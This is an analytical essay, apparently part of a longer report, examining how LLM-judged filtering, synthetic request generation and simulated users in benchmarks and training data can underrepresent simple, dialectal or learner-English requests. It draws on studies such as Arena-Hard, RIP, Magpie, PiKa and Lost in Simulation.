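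### From 200,000 requests to 500

The requests came from Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The selection had five steps:

1. The team removed duplicates, requests in other languages and conversations with more than one turn.
2. Software grouped the remaining requests by meaning into 4,000 topics.
3. GPT-4 Turbo checked each request against seven yes-or-no criteria. The number of yeses became the request's quality score.
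4. The team dropped every request that scored below 6 and every topic whose requests averaged below 5. More than 500 topics remained.
5. It picked 250 of those topics at random and took two requests from each.

Two invented requests show how the criteria work. The first is the Manchester tenant's request, written in fluent English so that grammar doesn't affect the grade: "My landlord has kept my deposit for three months. Please write him a short, polite letter asking for it back." The second is from a landlord who can program: "Write a Python script that reads a bank statement, matches each payment to a tenant even if the name is misspelled, and lists every deposit held for over 90 days."

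The yes and no grades for these two come from a plausible reading of the instructions, not from GPT-4 Turbo. The percentages come from a separate sample of 75,000 Chatbot Arena requests, which GPT-3.5 Turbo graded.

| Criterion | What the request must do | Requests that meet it | Letter | Script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | Ask for a well-defined output, with no ambiguity | 57% | Yes | Yes |
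| Domain knowledge | Test knowledge of a particular field | 63% | No | Yes |
| Complexity | Have several parts or levels | 35% | No | Yes |
| Problem-solving | Need a worked-out solution, not just facts or set steps | 35% | No | Yes |
| Creativity | Need a creative approach | 26% | No | No |
| Technical accuracy | Need a highly precise answer | 39% | No | Yes |
| Real-world application | Relate to practical use | 88% | Yes | Yes |
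| **Score** | | | **2** | **6** |

The script passes, but the deposit letter scores well below the cutoff. A lenient judge might give the letter points for domain knowledge and technical accuracy because it involves tenancy law, but that would only raise its score to 4. The tenant's original wording might also lose the point for specificity, because "for him" can be read two ways.

The letter fails because it is easy, though nothing is wrong with it. GPT-4 Turbo is told to judge how well a request can test an advanced AI assistant, and almost any assistant can write a polite letter. That judgment makes sense for building a test, but it becomes a problem when a developer treats it as a measure of whether the request is good.

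Writing errors seem to matter much less. One request that Li and colleagues show as meeting all seven criteria begins "you are given a task to detect number of faces", with no capital letter and a missing "the". The clear question "Who was the president of the US in 1975" met only four. An English learner who programs for a living would probably do better under these criteria than a native speaker who needs help with a letter. The two requests from RIP's software cluster suggested something similar, and the evidence here is about as thin.

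The topic rule can also remove a request because of the other requests in its topic. The average request in the 75,000 met 3.4 criteria, so a topic averaging 5 is unusually technical. If the tenant had sent a hard question about three flatmates, two contracts and a disputed deposit, it might have scored 6 and still been removed because most requests in its topic were for simple letters. Sampling two requests from each topic also gives a subject that thousands of people ask about the same weight as a rare one.

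### How far to trust the grades

The team checked GPT-4 Turbo's grades against those of other models, not people. For 200 requests, they took the majority vote of GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro as the correct answer, and GPT-4 Turbo agreed with it 85.6% of the time. This shows that large models from 2024 apply the criteria in much the same way, but it can't reveal mistakes that they all make.

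The figure is also less impressive if it counts each criterion separately. A judge that ignored the requests and always gave each criterion's more common answer, such as "yes" to real-world application and "no" to creativity, would have matched about 68% of the grades in the 75,000-request sample.

Errors matter more when the cutoff is strict. In that sample, 17.9% of requests scored 6 or more but only 0.2% scored 7, so nearly every request that passed had exactly the minimum score. Suppose GPT-4 Turbo gets each criterion wrong 14.4% of the time, independently of the others. A request that really meets six criteria would then pass only 45% of the time, and one that really meets five would pass 13% of the time.

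Random errors of this kind would affect all writers equally. A judge that made more errors on some people's requests would be a concern, but the team didn't break its results down by type of writer. When the team tried a different grader, Llama 3 70B, the resulting benchmark ranked ten models about as well as the original. That is reassuring about the ranking, but two graders can produce equally good rankings and still make the same errors on the same kinds of requests.

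### When the test favors the same requests as the filter

Arena-Hard contains hardly any vague or simple requests, so it is a poor test of whether removing them from training data does harm. Suppose a developer filters out such requests, trains a model on the rest, and sees its Arena-Hard score rise. This doesn't show that the discarded requests were worthless, because the model could have become worse at writing letters to landlords without any change in the score.

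The argument is circular even though the RIP filter and the Arena-Hard benchmark select requests by different methods. RIP doesn't check whether a request is specific, but its gap test often drops requests that can be read in several ways, and Arena-Hard's specificity criterion counts against the same requests. WildBench, another of the three benchmarks used to test RIP, also consists of requests chosen for difficulty.

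Meta's comparison of RIP with other filters offers some evidence that this matters. Four of the other filters raised scores on two difficult tests, Arena-Hard and WildBench, but lowered them on AlpacaEval2, whose requests people had selected by hand. Whether a developer adopted these filters would therefore have depended on which tests they ran. The tests also differ in other ways, such as how they correct for answer length. RIP raised scores on all three, so circularity is unlikely to explain all of its gain.

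The gap is widest for ambiguous requests. Arena-Hard instructs its judge, when comparing two answers to an ambiguous request like the tenant's "for him", to prefer a clarifying question over a guess. But the specificity criterion keeps most ambiguous requests out of the benchmark, and a filter like RIP keeps many of them out of the training data. A model could therefore stop asking clarifying questions without losing many points on the benchmark.

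Li and colleagues acknowledge that their seven criteria may favor technical subjects, and that the benchmark leaves out longer conversations and other languages.

### The case for hard requests

The best defense of the method is that a benchmark is meant to tell models apart. If every strong model writes the tenant a good letter, the tenant's request doesn't help rank those models.

To measure how well each benchmark separates models, Li and colleagues calculated a 95% confidence interval for each model's score and counted the pairs of models whose intervals did not overlap. Arena-Hard separated 87.4% of the pairs among 20 models, AlpacaEval2 83.2%, and MT-Bench, an older and smaller benchmark, 22.6%.

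A comparison with random requests from the same source is more useful. The team made this comparison on Chatbot Arena and on WildChat, where the same method had produced another benchmark of 250 requests. The Arena-Hard figures differ slightly here because the judge saw each pair of answers in only one order.

| Requests | Pairs of models separated | Rank correlation with Chatbot Arena votes |
|---|---|---|
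| Arena-Hard, 500 requests | 80.5% | 0.95 |
| Chatbot Arena, 500 at random | 74.7% | 0.65 |
| Chatbot Arena, another 500 at random | 76.3% | 0.73 |
| WildChat, 250 selected | 86.7% | 0.92 |
| WildChat, 250 at random | 75.6% | 0.46 |

Selecting hard requests improved separation by only 4 to 11 points. The large gain was in agreement with people's votes.

On a random sample of Chatbot Arena requests, GPT-4 Turbo as judge separated most of the models with confidence but put many of them in a different order from the human voters. This is odd, because the votes came from people who had typed ordinary Chatbot Arena requests, so a random sample should reproduce their ranking fairly well. Perhaps strong models' answers to easy requests differ mainly in style, and GPT-4 Turbo and human voters prefer different styles. If so, everyday requests make a poor test partly because the judge grades the answers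 poorly, and human raters might learn more about the models from them.

Arena-Hard can still be used to rank leading models, but these problems limit what a developer can conclude from it about a filter. Requests that all strong models handle well don't help rank those models, but a developer needs them to notice when a model trained on filtered data has stopped handling them well. RIP's main experiments also used an 8-billion-parameter model, which can't be assumed to write a good letter every time.

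A direct test would be to set aside 500 of the 15,462 requests that RIP removed, have models trained on the filtered and unfiltered data answer them, and ask people to compare the answers. Many of the 500 would be story fragments with no instruction, so the raters would first have to pick out the requests where the user wanted something.

### Judges in languages other than English

Arena-Hard avoids other languages altogether. Developers who do use judges in other languages need to know whether the grades mean the same thing there.

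Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, gave five LLM judges the same correct answers in different languages (25 in total, including German and Telugu). The answers covered reading questions, math, translation, summaries and dialogue. The study used Fleiss' kappa to measure how consistent each judge's verdicts were across languages, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The paper reports an average kappa of about 0.3, but the results in its main table average 0.24 for yes-or-no verdicts and 0.17 for grades from 1 to 5.

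Those numbers understate how consistent some of the judges are. GPT-3.5 correctly accepted 97.7% of the answers to reading questions, but its kappa was only 0.14 because it rejected so few answers that chance alone would produce high agreement. The figures imply that its verdicts in any two languages matched about 96% of the time. The math results are more worrying. GPT-4o, the most consistent judge overall, accepted 85% of the correct math answers, and its kappa of 0.24 implies that its verdicts in two languages differed on about one answer in five. One judge's verdicts on math answers in Telugu matched its verdicts in English no more often than chance would predict.

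Neither larger models nor multilingual training reliably improved consistency. Asking the judge to explain its verdict helped, and taking a majority vote of three judges helped in most cases. All five judges are now old, and newer ones may be more consistent.

It also takes native speakers to establish whether a consistent judge is right. In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) tested models on Igbo, a language of roughly 30 million people in Nigeria. They had the models explain customs and proverbs, such as what a family reads into a kola nut that breaks into exactly five pieces. On 1,238 answers, an LLM judge agreed closely with human ratings of the quality of the Igbo (a weighted kappa of 0.83) but hardly at all on whether the cultural content was accurate (0.11).

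One reason may be that models are worse at the subject in Igbo. Llama 3.3 70B, also one of Fu and Liu's judges, answered 99.0% of the study's multiple-choice questions correctly in English but 46.1% when everything was in Igbo.

Chitale, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *UPDESH*, compared GPT-4o's ratings of 2,000 model-written items with native speakers' ratings in five Indian languages (Assamese, Gujarati, Hindi, Malayalam and Punjabi) and found a different pattern. The ratings agreed strongly on whether an item was toxic but less on whether its language sounded plausible, which is close to the quality that the Igbo judge rated well.

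The two results may not conflict, because the texts were so different. Nearly everything in the Indian data was good, and only 27 of 10,000 ratings were zeros, so raters were mostly separating acceptable from excellent language. The Igbo answers came from eight models of very different ability, and it is easier to agree that an answer in broken Igbo is bad. The strong agreement on toxicity means little, because there was almost no toxic text.

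Many researchers skip such checks. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviews 33 papers that used LLM judges in multilingual work. Of these, 23 compared the judge with people or with known correct answers in at least one language, sometimes only English. Eight made no check at all, and three of those eight used LLMs to judge text in languages with little digital text, such as Nepali and Yoruba.

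The errors don't always hurt speakers of these languages. The same survey cites work on nine languages in which GPT-4 tended to give higher scores than people did, most of all in languages with less data or a non-Latin script. A filter built on such a judge would keep too many texts in those languages, including bad ones.

### Dialects

Hardly anyone has tested how an LLM judge grades the same request in two dialects of English. The closest studies look at what models associate with a dialect.

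*From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) gave ten models texts in different kinds of English and measured the probability each model assigned to positive and negative adjectives in three housing situations. All ten rated African American Language (AAL) and Nigerian Pidgin below mainstream American English. The models associated the two varieties with different stereotypes, so they were not simply marking down all non-standard English. These results are relevant to LLM judges that read tenants' requests, but an association with unflattering adjectives does not establish that a judge would give a low grade to a tenant's question about a deposit.

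LLM judges may show more dialect bias when they compare texts directly, as the title of *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) claims. Grammar may also affect their judgments more than slang does. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, sentence structure was the strongest trigger of the models' preference for mainstream English. However, the tests of reward models on AAL gave mixed results, and tests of LLM judges could well do the same.

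### Learners' English

There is far more research on learners, because schools and testing companies want software to mark essays. Unlike a request filter, an essay marker is supposed to reward good English, so these studies are most relevant to a judge whose instructions mention clarity or writing quality.

Gayed (2026), in *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, used the same 12,100 TOEFL essays on which Gururangan and colleagues had tried the GPT-3 filter. The essays come from speakers of 11 languages, with 1,100 essays per language, and the public data include a low, medium or high band for each essay, based on examiners' marks. Gayed used a version of Google's Gemma 3, trained on 480 other marked essays, to score all 12,100 from 0 to 5. The model put 77.8% of them in the right band.

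Within each band, essays by speakers of European languages scored higher than essays by speakers of Chinese, Japanese and Korean. The gap was 0.33 points in the medium band, 0.30 in the high band and 0.21 in the low band. The model moved up 52% of the European writers' essays that examiners had placed in the low band, but only 34% of the East Asian writers'. Turkish speakers, like the tenant, scored almost exactly average for their band.

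Gayed ruled out the number of training essays from each group as a cause. The two remaining explanations are that the model reacts to habits of phrasing or organization that examiners ignore, and that the European writers' essays really are better within each broad band. The public data can't settle this, but the share of each group's essays in each band allows a rough estimate of the real difference in quality. If each group's true marks follow a normal distribution, European writers should lead by about 0.1 points in the medium band, where the gap in the model's scores was 0.33, and by about 0.2 in the high band, where it was 0.30. Examiners' mistakes would raise both estimates. Real differences in quality therefore probably explain some of the gap, and more of it in the high band than in the medium one.

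General chat models without such training are harder to assess. Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, had GPT-4o mark 5,592 essays by American school students and guess, in a separate session, whether each writer was a native speaker. When it guessed correctly, the gap between its marks and the human marks was 0.21 points larger for non-native writers than for native ones, on a six-point scale. When it guessed wrongly or was unsure, the gap was almost the same for both groups.

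The study doesn't show that GPT-4o identifies learners and then treats them unfairly. A larger scoring error can be in the writer's favor. The essays that GPT-4o correctly labeled non-native also probably had the most mistakes typical of learners, which could make them harder to score regardless of the label. GPT-4o's labels were right only about 82% of the time, while labeling every writer native would have been right 90% of the time. It did better than that simple rule only on essays about distance learning, the topic that two-thirds of the 561 non-native writers had written on.

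The most encouraging result comes from a task that wasn't meant to test English. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Bias on English Language Learners in Automatic Scoring*, trained BERT, a small older language model, to mark short science answers by 13- and 14-year-olds in California. When the training data were large, the gap between English learners' and other students' scores matched the gap in the human marks. With only about 200 learners' answers per question, some versions of the model made the gap smaller than it was in the human marks. The model copies the human marks, so any unfairness in them would remain. Still, a model trained on enough human-marked answers can grade the content of learners' answers about as people do, whereas a chat model working from a paragraph of instructions hasn't had that training.

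### Which biases can remove a request

When an LLM judge compares two answers to the same request, any bias against the request's dialect affects both answers alike and mostly cancels out. The bias doesn't cancel when a judge grades requests against a cutoff, because the request in dialect gets a lower score but has to meet the same cutoff as everyone else's.

| Bias in the judge | Can it change which requests stay? | Can it change which answer wins? |
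|---|---|---|
| Favoring technical or complex requests | Yes | Rarely |
| Marking down dialect or learner English | Yes | Mainly if the two answers differ in dialect |
| Inconsistency across languages | Yes, in multilingual data | Yes |
| Poor knowledge of a culture | Possibly | Yes |
| Favoring long or heavily formatted answers | No | Yes |
| Favoring its own developer's models | No | Yes |

The biases in the last two rows can be large. Li and colleagues told Llama 3.1 70B to explain everything in as much detail as possible, and its Arena-Hard score rose from 44.5 to 53.5. A statistical correction for length and formatting removed the advantage. GPT-4 Turbo ranked OpenAI's models an average of 0.6 places higher than human voters did, and Anthropic's 0.8 places lower. A judge that prefers long answers would leave the tenant's request in the data but pair it with a wordier letter than the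 landlord needs.

The "No" in those rows applies only when the judge grades the request itself. A filter like RIP selects requests by the scores of their answers, so any bias in how a judge grades answers can also remove requests.

Even a moderate bias can remove many requests if the cutoff is strict. In Gayed's study, the average gap between the European and East Asian groups was about 0.55 standard deviations among essays in the same band. RIP kept about 23% of requests overall. If a request filter had a gap of that size and kept 23% of the European writers' requests, it would keep only about 10% of the East Asian writers' requests.

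## Requests written by models, and models playing users

A developer who finds users' requests too messy can have a model write new ones. If those are all in clear, complete, standard English, a chat model trained on them gets few examples of English learners' errors, dialect or three-word messages. The same problem arises with simulated users, the models that play the user when developers train or test a chat model on longer conversations.

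### A request from an empty turn

One method needs no examples. Chat models learn from conversations in which one marker opens the user's turn and another opens the assistant's. *MAGPIE* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) gave two Llama 3 chat models only the marker that opens the user's turn. A language model continues whatever text it gets, so each model wrote the kind of request that usually comes next. *MAGPIE* then had the same model answer each request. This produced 4 million pairs of requests and answers, which cost about $0.12 per thousand with the smaller model and $1.10 with the larger one.

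Magpie works even on models trained to predict only the answers. Xu and colleagues hypothesize that such models still retain some memory of the requests in their alignment data. If so, the kinds of requests Meta filtered out of Llama's alignment data will also be rare among those Magpie generates from Llama.

A developer can then filter the output. The team had the smaller Llama rate each request from "very poor" to "excellent" for clarity, specificity and coherence. A "good" request had to be "clear, specific, and mostly well-formed", and the Manchester tenant's "how i can write letter for him" might well not count as mostly well-formed. The team kept only requests rated good or excellent and at least medium in difficulty for the smaller model's data, while the main setting for the larger model's data also allowed average requests. All but one of the published settings then keep the examples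 with the longest answers, which works against anyone who needs a short letter, much as RIP's length test does.

When the team made Llama's word choices more random, the requests became much more varied, but their average quality rating fell slightly.

An 8-billion-parameter Llama trained on 300,000 filtered Magpie examples scored 25.1 on AlpacaEval2, compared with 14.6 for one trained on 652,000 WildChat conversations. The two datasets differ in their answers as well as their requests, because OpenAI's models answered the WildChat users and Llama answered itself. Training on requests from the smaller Llama gave a score of 22.7 with that Llama's own answers but 15.0 with answers from Qwen2-7B, almost level with WildChat. On Arena-Hard, the version with Qwen2-7B's answers still led WildChat by 13.7 to 8.7. Xu and colleagues conclude that Magpie's success depends little on which model writes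 the answers, but the AlpacaEval2 scores suggest that it depends heavily on this.

### Eight filtered requests as a pattern

Yu and colleagues used the RIP filter to make synthetic requests as well as to remove real ones. In their method, Self-RIP, they showed Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct eight requests at a time, chosen at random from those RIP had kept, and had it write another like them. They discarded near-copies and requests containing words such as "image" or "graph". Once they had 20,000 requests, they applied RIP again with the same cutoffs.

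| Requests | Filtered with RIP afterward? | Number used | AlpacaEval2 | Arena-Hard | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat users' | No | 20,000 | 48.4 | 37.9 | 41.5 |
| WildChat users' | Yes | 4,538 | 57.8 | 43.1 | 45.6 |
| Llama's, from unfiltered examples | No | 20,000 | 49.1 | 38.5 | 40.0 |
| Llama's, from unfiltered examples | Yes | 16,261 | 58.3 | 40.9 | 44.1 |
| Llama's, from filtered examples | No | 20,000 | 53.6 | 43.7 | 44.8 |
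| Llama's, from filtered examples (Self-RIP) | Yes | 18,812 | 60.2 | 42.1 | 42.5 |

Yu and colleagues report that Self-RIP outperforms human-written requests, but filtering accounts for most of the difference on AlpacaEval2. Self-RIP scored 60.2 on that test, compared with 57.8 for real requests that had been through the same filter and 48.4 for 20,000 unfiltered ones. Without filtering, Llama's requests did about as well as people's. The 4,538 filtered real requests beat Self-RIP's 18,812 on the other two tests, most clearly on WildBench. WildChat training data has some advantage there because WildBench draws on the same users, but it is also the closest of the three tests to what those users wanted.

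RIP kept 94% of the Self-RIP requests and 81% of those Llama had written from unfiltered examples, but only 23% of users' requests. Llama presumably writes requests on topics and in wording it handles well, so its answers to them are more consistent. If a developer applied RIP to an equal mix of users' and Self-RIP requests, users' requests would make up only about 19% of what was left.

### Requests for experts

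More recent synthetic data has moved further from everyday needs. In *PiKa*, Yin, Liang and colleagues (2025) started with PersonaHub, a large public collection of descriptions of invented people, and kept only the complex ones in fields such as medicine, law and engineering. GPT-4o then wrote one knowledge-intensive request for each. The team kept requests that were challenging, safe and informative, and a reward model picked the best of several answers to each.

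GPT-4o rated the difficulty of the requests on a ten-point scale, and PiKa's averaged 7.39 while Magpie's averaged 2.65. A rating of 1 or 2 means that a task needs only elementary knowledge, and the tenant's letter would probably fall in that range. PiKa's requests average 424 characters, or roughly 70 words, while the tenant's request has 16 words.

PiKa's 30,000 examples raised a Llama model's AlpacaEval2 score to 32.8, compared with 24.1 for 300,000 Magpie examples. Difficulty seems to be part of the reason. When models were trained on smaller sets written for personas, those given easy requests scored 21.9, medium ones 24.4 and expert ones 31.0. PiKa's answers are also very long, averaging over 5,300 characters, and GPT-4o both wrote the data and graded the results. PiKa kept its lead over Magpie when GPT-5 did the grading, so GPT-4o's grading can't explain the whole lead.

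Yin and colleagues argue that what a model learns from hard requests carries over to simpler ones. This is plausible for the content of an answer, since a model that can draft a complex contract can surely draft a letter about a deposit. But a long, polished request from an imaginary lawyer gives the model no practice in working out what an unclear phrase like "for him" means.

### What people type and models rarely write

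The clearest difference between real and synthetic requests is length. *The Coverage Illusion* (2026) compared three synthetic sets of 1,000 requests each with 1,000 messages people had sent to a Danish service that looks up documents to answer questions.

| | Real users | GPT-5.2 | GPT-3.5, asked for keywords | GPT-3.5, asked for natural questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average words | 7.0 | 21.5 | 6.5 | 14.4 |
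| One word | 8.8% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Two or three words | 18.5% | 0.2% | 10.9% | 0.6% |

Only 21% of the real messages were well-formed sentences. Of the real messages, 27% had three words or fewer, compared with 11% in the set written as keywords. A developer who checked only average length would miss this difference, because the two averages are nearly the same. People may have used this service like a search engine and might write more to a chatbot. *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (2025) also found that people's search queries were shorter than models', but it had only 82 queries.

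The requests also differ in topic. Llama itself labeled over half of those in the larger Magpie set as seeking information, while WildChat users mostly wanted help with writing. The two studies used different categories, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but a developer who replaced WildChat with Magpie would probably lose many requests for help with writing, including letters to landlords.

Language is the easiest difference to fix. Xu and colleagues got a model to write requests in Chinese by first instructing it, in Chinese, to act as an assistant for Chinese speakers. But a developer has to think to include each language, and the model has to know it well.

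Spelling and grammar are harder to judge because none of these studies counted errors. The sample requests from Magpie are in complete, correctly punctuated English sentences, but a few samples chosen for publication are weak evidence.

People can't always tell a synthetic request from a real one. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) had raters rank 120 sets of three requests by how likely a real person was to type them. Each set had one real request, one made from a template and one written by a model, all with the same topic, purpose and opinion. The instructions listed typos, casual wording and missing detail as signs of a real user. Even so, human raters did not rank the model's requests as less realistic than the real ones, and LLM raters ranked them as more realistic.

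This is consistent with the findings on length, because each synthetic request can look like something a person might type while the whole set contains almost no one-word messages. It also means a developer can't rely on an LLM judge to check whether a set of requests is realistic.

### Whether personas bring the variety back

The usual remedy is to ask the model to write in the voices of many different people, as the teams behind Tülu 3 and PiKa did. *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting* (Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan, 2025) tested how varied the resulting requests are. One measure is how much a compression program shrinks a set of requests, since repetitive text shrinks more. Two sets written by people shrank by factors of 2.47 and 2.58, PersonaHub's requests by 2.84, and Tülu 3's persona requests by 3.20. The persona sets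 were also more repetitive on the study's four other measures, including how often long phrases recurred.

Some of the repetition in the Tülu 3 set may be deliberate, because the set is meant to teach models to follow exact instructions. The two comparison sets were also written by people producing training data, not by users with their own needs. The study measured vocabulary and repeated phrases, but not dialect or fluency.

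Kambhatla and colleagues had two models do 100 creative writing tasks as 100 different people, using either a full description, such as a PR manager who knows about press releases for influencers, or just "a PR manager". The texts varied about as much with the full descriptions as with the short ones. This evidence is indirect, because the texts were answers to requests, not requests. But a persona usually specifies what somebody does for a living and leaves out how they write.

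Telling a model its persona's background doesn't reliably make it write in the right dialect either. In *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, Dunlap and McCoy (2026) told three models to play an African American man or woman from a particular city telling their life story in an interview. They compared the results with real interviews of African American Language (AAL) speakers.

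| Times per 10,000 sentences | AAL speakers | Gemma 2 | Llama 3 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Be" for habits ("he be doing too much") | 30 | 5 | 14 | 11 |
| "Ain't" | 85 | 254 | 159 | 0.7 |
| Double negatives ("don't never") | 515 | 188 | 231 | 23 |

Gemma and Llama overused "ain't", the best known of these features, and underused the other two. GPT-4o mini almost never wrote "ain't". Many African Americans don't speak AAL, so standard English isn't necessarily wrong for an African American persona. But even when the study explicitly requested tweets in AAL, Llama used habitual "be" about a tenth as often as people did. The interviews also relied on stereotypes, including absent fathers, dangerous streets and basketball as a way out.

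These are small, older models, and newer ones may do better. But a developer who asked a model to write requests from "diverse Americans" could still get stereotyped content with little of the grammar that a chat model needs to be trained on.

Showing a model real examples may work better than describing the user it should imitate. *Helping the Helper* (2026) generated synthetic questions like those older adults ask about technology by showing GPT-4o real questions with particular traits, such as rambling or leaving out essential details, each paired with an expert's clearer version. It avoided telling GPT-4o to write as an older adult because that could invite stereotypes. The synthetic questions averaged 59 tokens and the clearer versions 24. The paper reports that the synthetic questions mirrored how older adults write, but its evidence is limited to length and variety of vocabulary. The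 method also needs real questions from the people concerned, so it can expand a small collection but can't replace one.

### People and simulated users on the same tasks

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) directly compared simulated users with several groups of people. It used τ-Bench, a test in which a model works as a customer service agent for an online shop and can look up and change orders. In one task, a customer wants to swap a desk lamp for the cheapest one available, have the difference put on a gift card, and be told the amount. The agent succeeds only if it leaves the shop's database exactly right and tells the customer everything they asked for.

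The agent was always GPT-4o. To sort the tasks by difficulty, the team had another copy of GPT-4o play the customer five times on each task. They then grouped the tasks into six levels by the agent's success rate, from 0% to 100%. The team picked three tasks from each level and removed names and hints about personality from the instructions.

People then played the customer in four of the 18 tasks each, two harder and two easier. The team asked them to chat as they normally would. The American participants were either white people who said they mostly speak mainstream American English or Black people who said they mostly speak AAL, in three age groups. Participants in India, Kenya and Nigeria were aged 18 to 34. Every participant said they were at least proficient in English, and most groups had about 40 people.

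| Participants | Agent's success rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream English speakers, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| AAL speakers, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| Mainstream English speakers, 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| AAL speakers, 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The calibration error measures how badly simulated users predict the agent's success with people. At each difficulty level, the team took the gap between the two success rates, ignoring its direction, and then averaged the gaps:

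calibration error = sum over the six levels of (share of people's tasks at that level × |success rate with people − success rate with simulated users|)

For all the American participants together, the error was 15.1 points. On the hardest tasks, the agent never succeeded with simulated users but succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On tasks where it succeeded 60% of the time with simulated users, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time with people. These gaps run in opposite directions and would mostly cancel out in a plain average, so the agent's overall success rates look fairly close, at 50.0% with simulated users and 45.2% with Americans.

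The simulation's errors nearly cancelled out for mainstream English speakers, whose overall success rate was 50.6%. A developer who tested only with simulated users would have estimated that rate almost exactly, but would have overestimated the overall rate for AAL speakers by more than 10 points.

The higher calibration error for AAL speakers is partly the same finding as their lower success rate, because the average of the gaps can't be smaller than the gap between the averages, which is 10.6 points for AAL speakers and 0.6 for mainstream speakers. Some of the error in every group probably comes from the way the team sorted the tasks. A task that failed five times out of five may have failed by chance, and would sometimes succeed in more runs with the same simulated user. This would make simulated users look too pessimistic on the hardest tasks and too optimistic on the easiest. But it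 affects both dialect groups, so it is unlikely to explain why one has a much larger error.

The difference in success is better supported, because it remained after the team controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty (p < 0.001). It also grew with age, from 8 points among the youngest participants to 19 among those 55 and over, although that oldest group included only 22 AAL speakers.

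The reason the agent did worse is less clear. It took the right action with a wrong detail more often for AAL speakers (39.0% of tasks, compared with 25.2%), which could mean it misread them. But the study doesn't report how much AAL the participants typed, and the two groups' messages were almost equally long and equally polite. The team read 45 failed conversations with people and attributed 62% of the failures to the user, often because of misunderstanding or incomplete instructions, and 24% to the agent. It did not break this down by dialect. Participants also had to read and carry out someone else's detailed instructions, which is harder than asking for something they want.

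The differences between countries were not statistically significant, but with about 40 people in each, the study could have missed a moderate gap. It also left out anyone with weak English, and a Kenyan who is still learning English could have a very different experience from the Kenyans who took part.

The team chose GPT-4o, released in May 2024, partly because newer models might have seen the tasks during training. Current agents would probably succeed far more often, so the 39.4% figure doesn't measure how well they serve AAL speakers today. The study tested no other agent, so it can't show whether the gap between groups has narrowed.

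The simulated customers used words such as "please" and "sorry" in 39% of their messages, twice as often as people did, and also asked questions twice as often. When the team told them to be less polite, the calibration error fell by 4.9 points for AAL speakers and 6.2 for Indians but rose by 2.4 for mainstream English speakers. The team also gave each simulated customer a persona with a typical first name and a city such as Mumbai or Nairobi. The error fell by 7.9 points for Indians, barely changed for Nigerians and rose by 8.6 for Kenyans. The conversations showed no obvious differences in language between countries, so the personas didn't make the customers write like people from those places.

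### Simulators trained on real users

Two research teams have trained simulated users on what real users typed, instead of telling a chat model to act like a user. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* trained a small chat model through conversations with different simulators, with LLM judges scoring the conversations. Then 283 people did writing tasks with two versions of the chat model side by side and chose the better reply at each turn.

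Practice with a role-playing model achieved nothing that people noticed, since they preferred the practiced version to the original only 51% of the time. With a simulator trained on WildChat users' messages, this rose to 58%. On WildBench, the study also tested steps in between:

| Simulator used for practice | Wins against the original chat model |
|---|---|
| Role-playing model | 55.4% |
| Role-playing model, starting from a real user's first message | 59.9% |
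| Role-playing model with varied personas | 61.3% |
| Model trained on WildChat users' messages | 68.4% |

Personas helped, but the version with personas did not significantly outperform the one that borrowed a real opening message. Using a more capable role-playing model didn't help significantly either, but making the trained simulator larger did. The study suggests that a stronger role-player writes more fluently but no more like a person.

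*Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* addresses the tendency of trained simulators to wander off task. Its simulator, UserLM-2.0, earns one reward for conveying everything the imaginary user wants and another for fooling a detector trained to recognize simulated users. The team retrained the detector every 25 steps so that the simulator couldn't keep fooling it with the same trick. Simulators rewarded by an LLM judge instead of the detector ended up less natural than one with no reward for naturalness.

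By the study's criteria, 46.2% of UserLM-2.0's conversations were both complete and natural enough to use, compared with 14.1% for the best earlier simulator. UserLM-2.0 is still wordier than real users, with a median of 59 words for each part of a request, compared with 34 for real users and between 77 and 190 for the role-playing chat models. The role-playing models also put 70 to 77% of the request in the first message, while real users started with 56% and added the rest later.

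These simulators can imitate only the users whose conversations get through the teams' own filters. The first team trained one simulator on the original WildChat log and another, for testing, on the larger release:

| Conversations left after each step | Original log | Larger release |
|---|---|---|
| Removing toxic conversations | 837,989 | 3,199,860 |
| Removing duplicates, and overlap between the logs | 826,319 | 2,110,103 |
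| Keeping only English | 474,405 | 1,016,665 |
| Removing those that open with a common phrase | 301,396 | 247,830 |

The first step had taken 1.54 million conversations out of the larger release, and the last step removed three-quarters of what remained. Much of this was probably automatic traffic, but the last step would also have removed learners' conversations that opened with a popular copied prompt, such as one asking the chatbot to correct their English. After its own filters, including the one against single-message conversations, UserLM-2.0 kept 199,249 of the 3,199,860 conversations, or 6%. If AAL is as rare in those as in WildChat's requests generally, only about 240 contain any.

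The training rewards can remove behavior as well. UserLM-2.0 gets no reward for a conversation in which it repeats one of its earlier messages word for word, because badly trained simulators often get stuck that way. People repeat themselves too, particularly when the chatbot hasn't understood them. About 12% of the real conversations in the study's test set failed the quality check that includes this rule, though some of those failures may be the checker's mistakes. A simulator trained this way will rarely act like someone who resends a sentence because they don't know how else to put it.

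## What users with less fluent or less standard English receive

The finished models mostly don't serve everyone equally well, although many of the gaps are small and some favor the less fluent writer. Dropping and replacing people's requests matters more because of these gaps.

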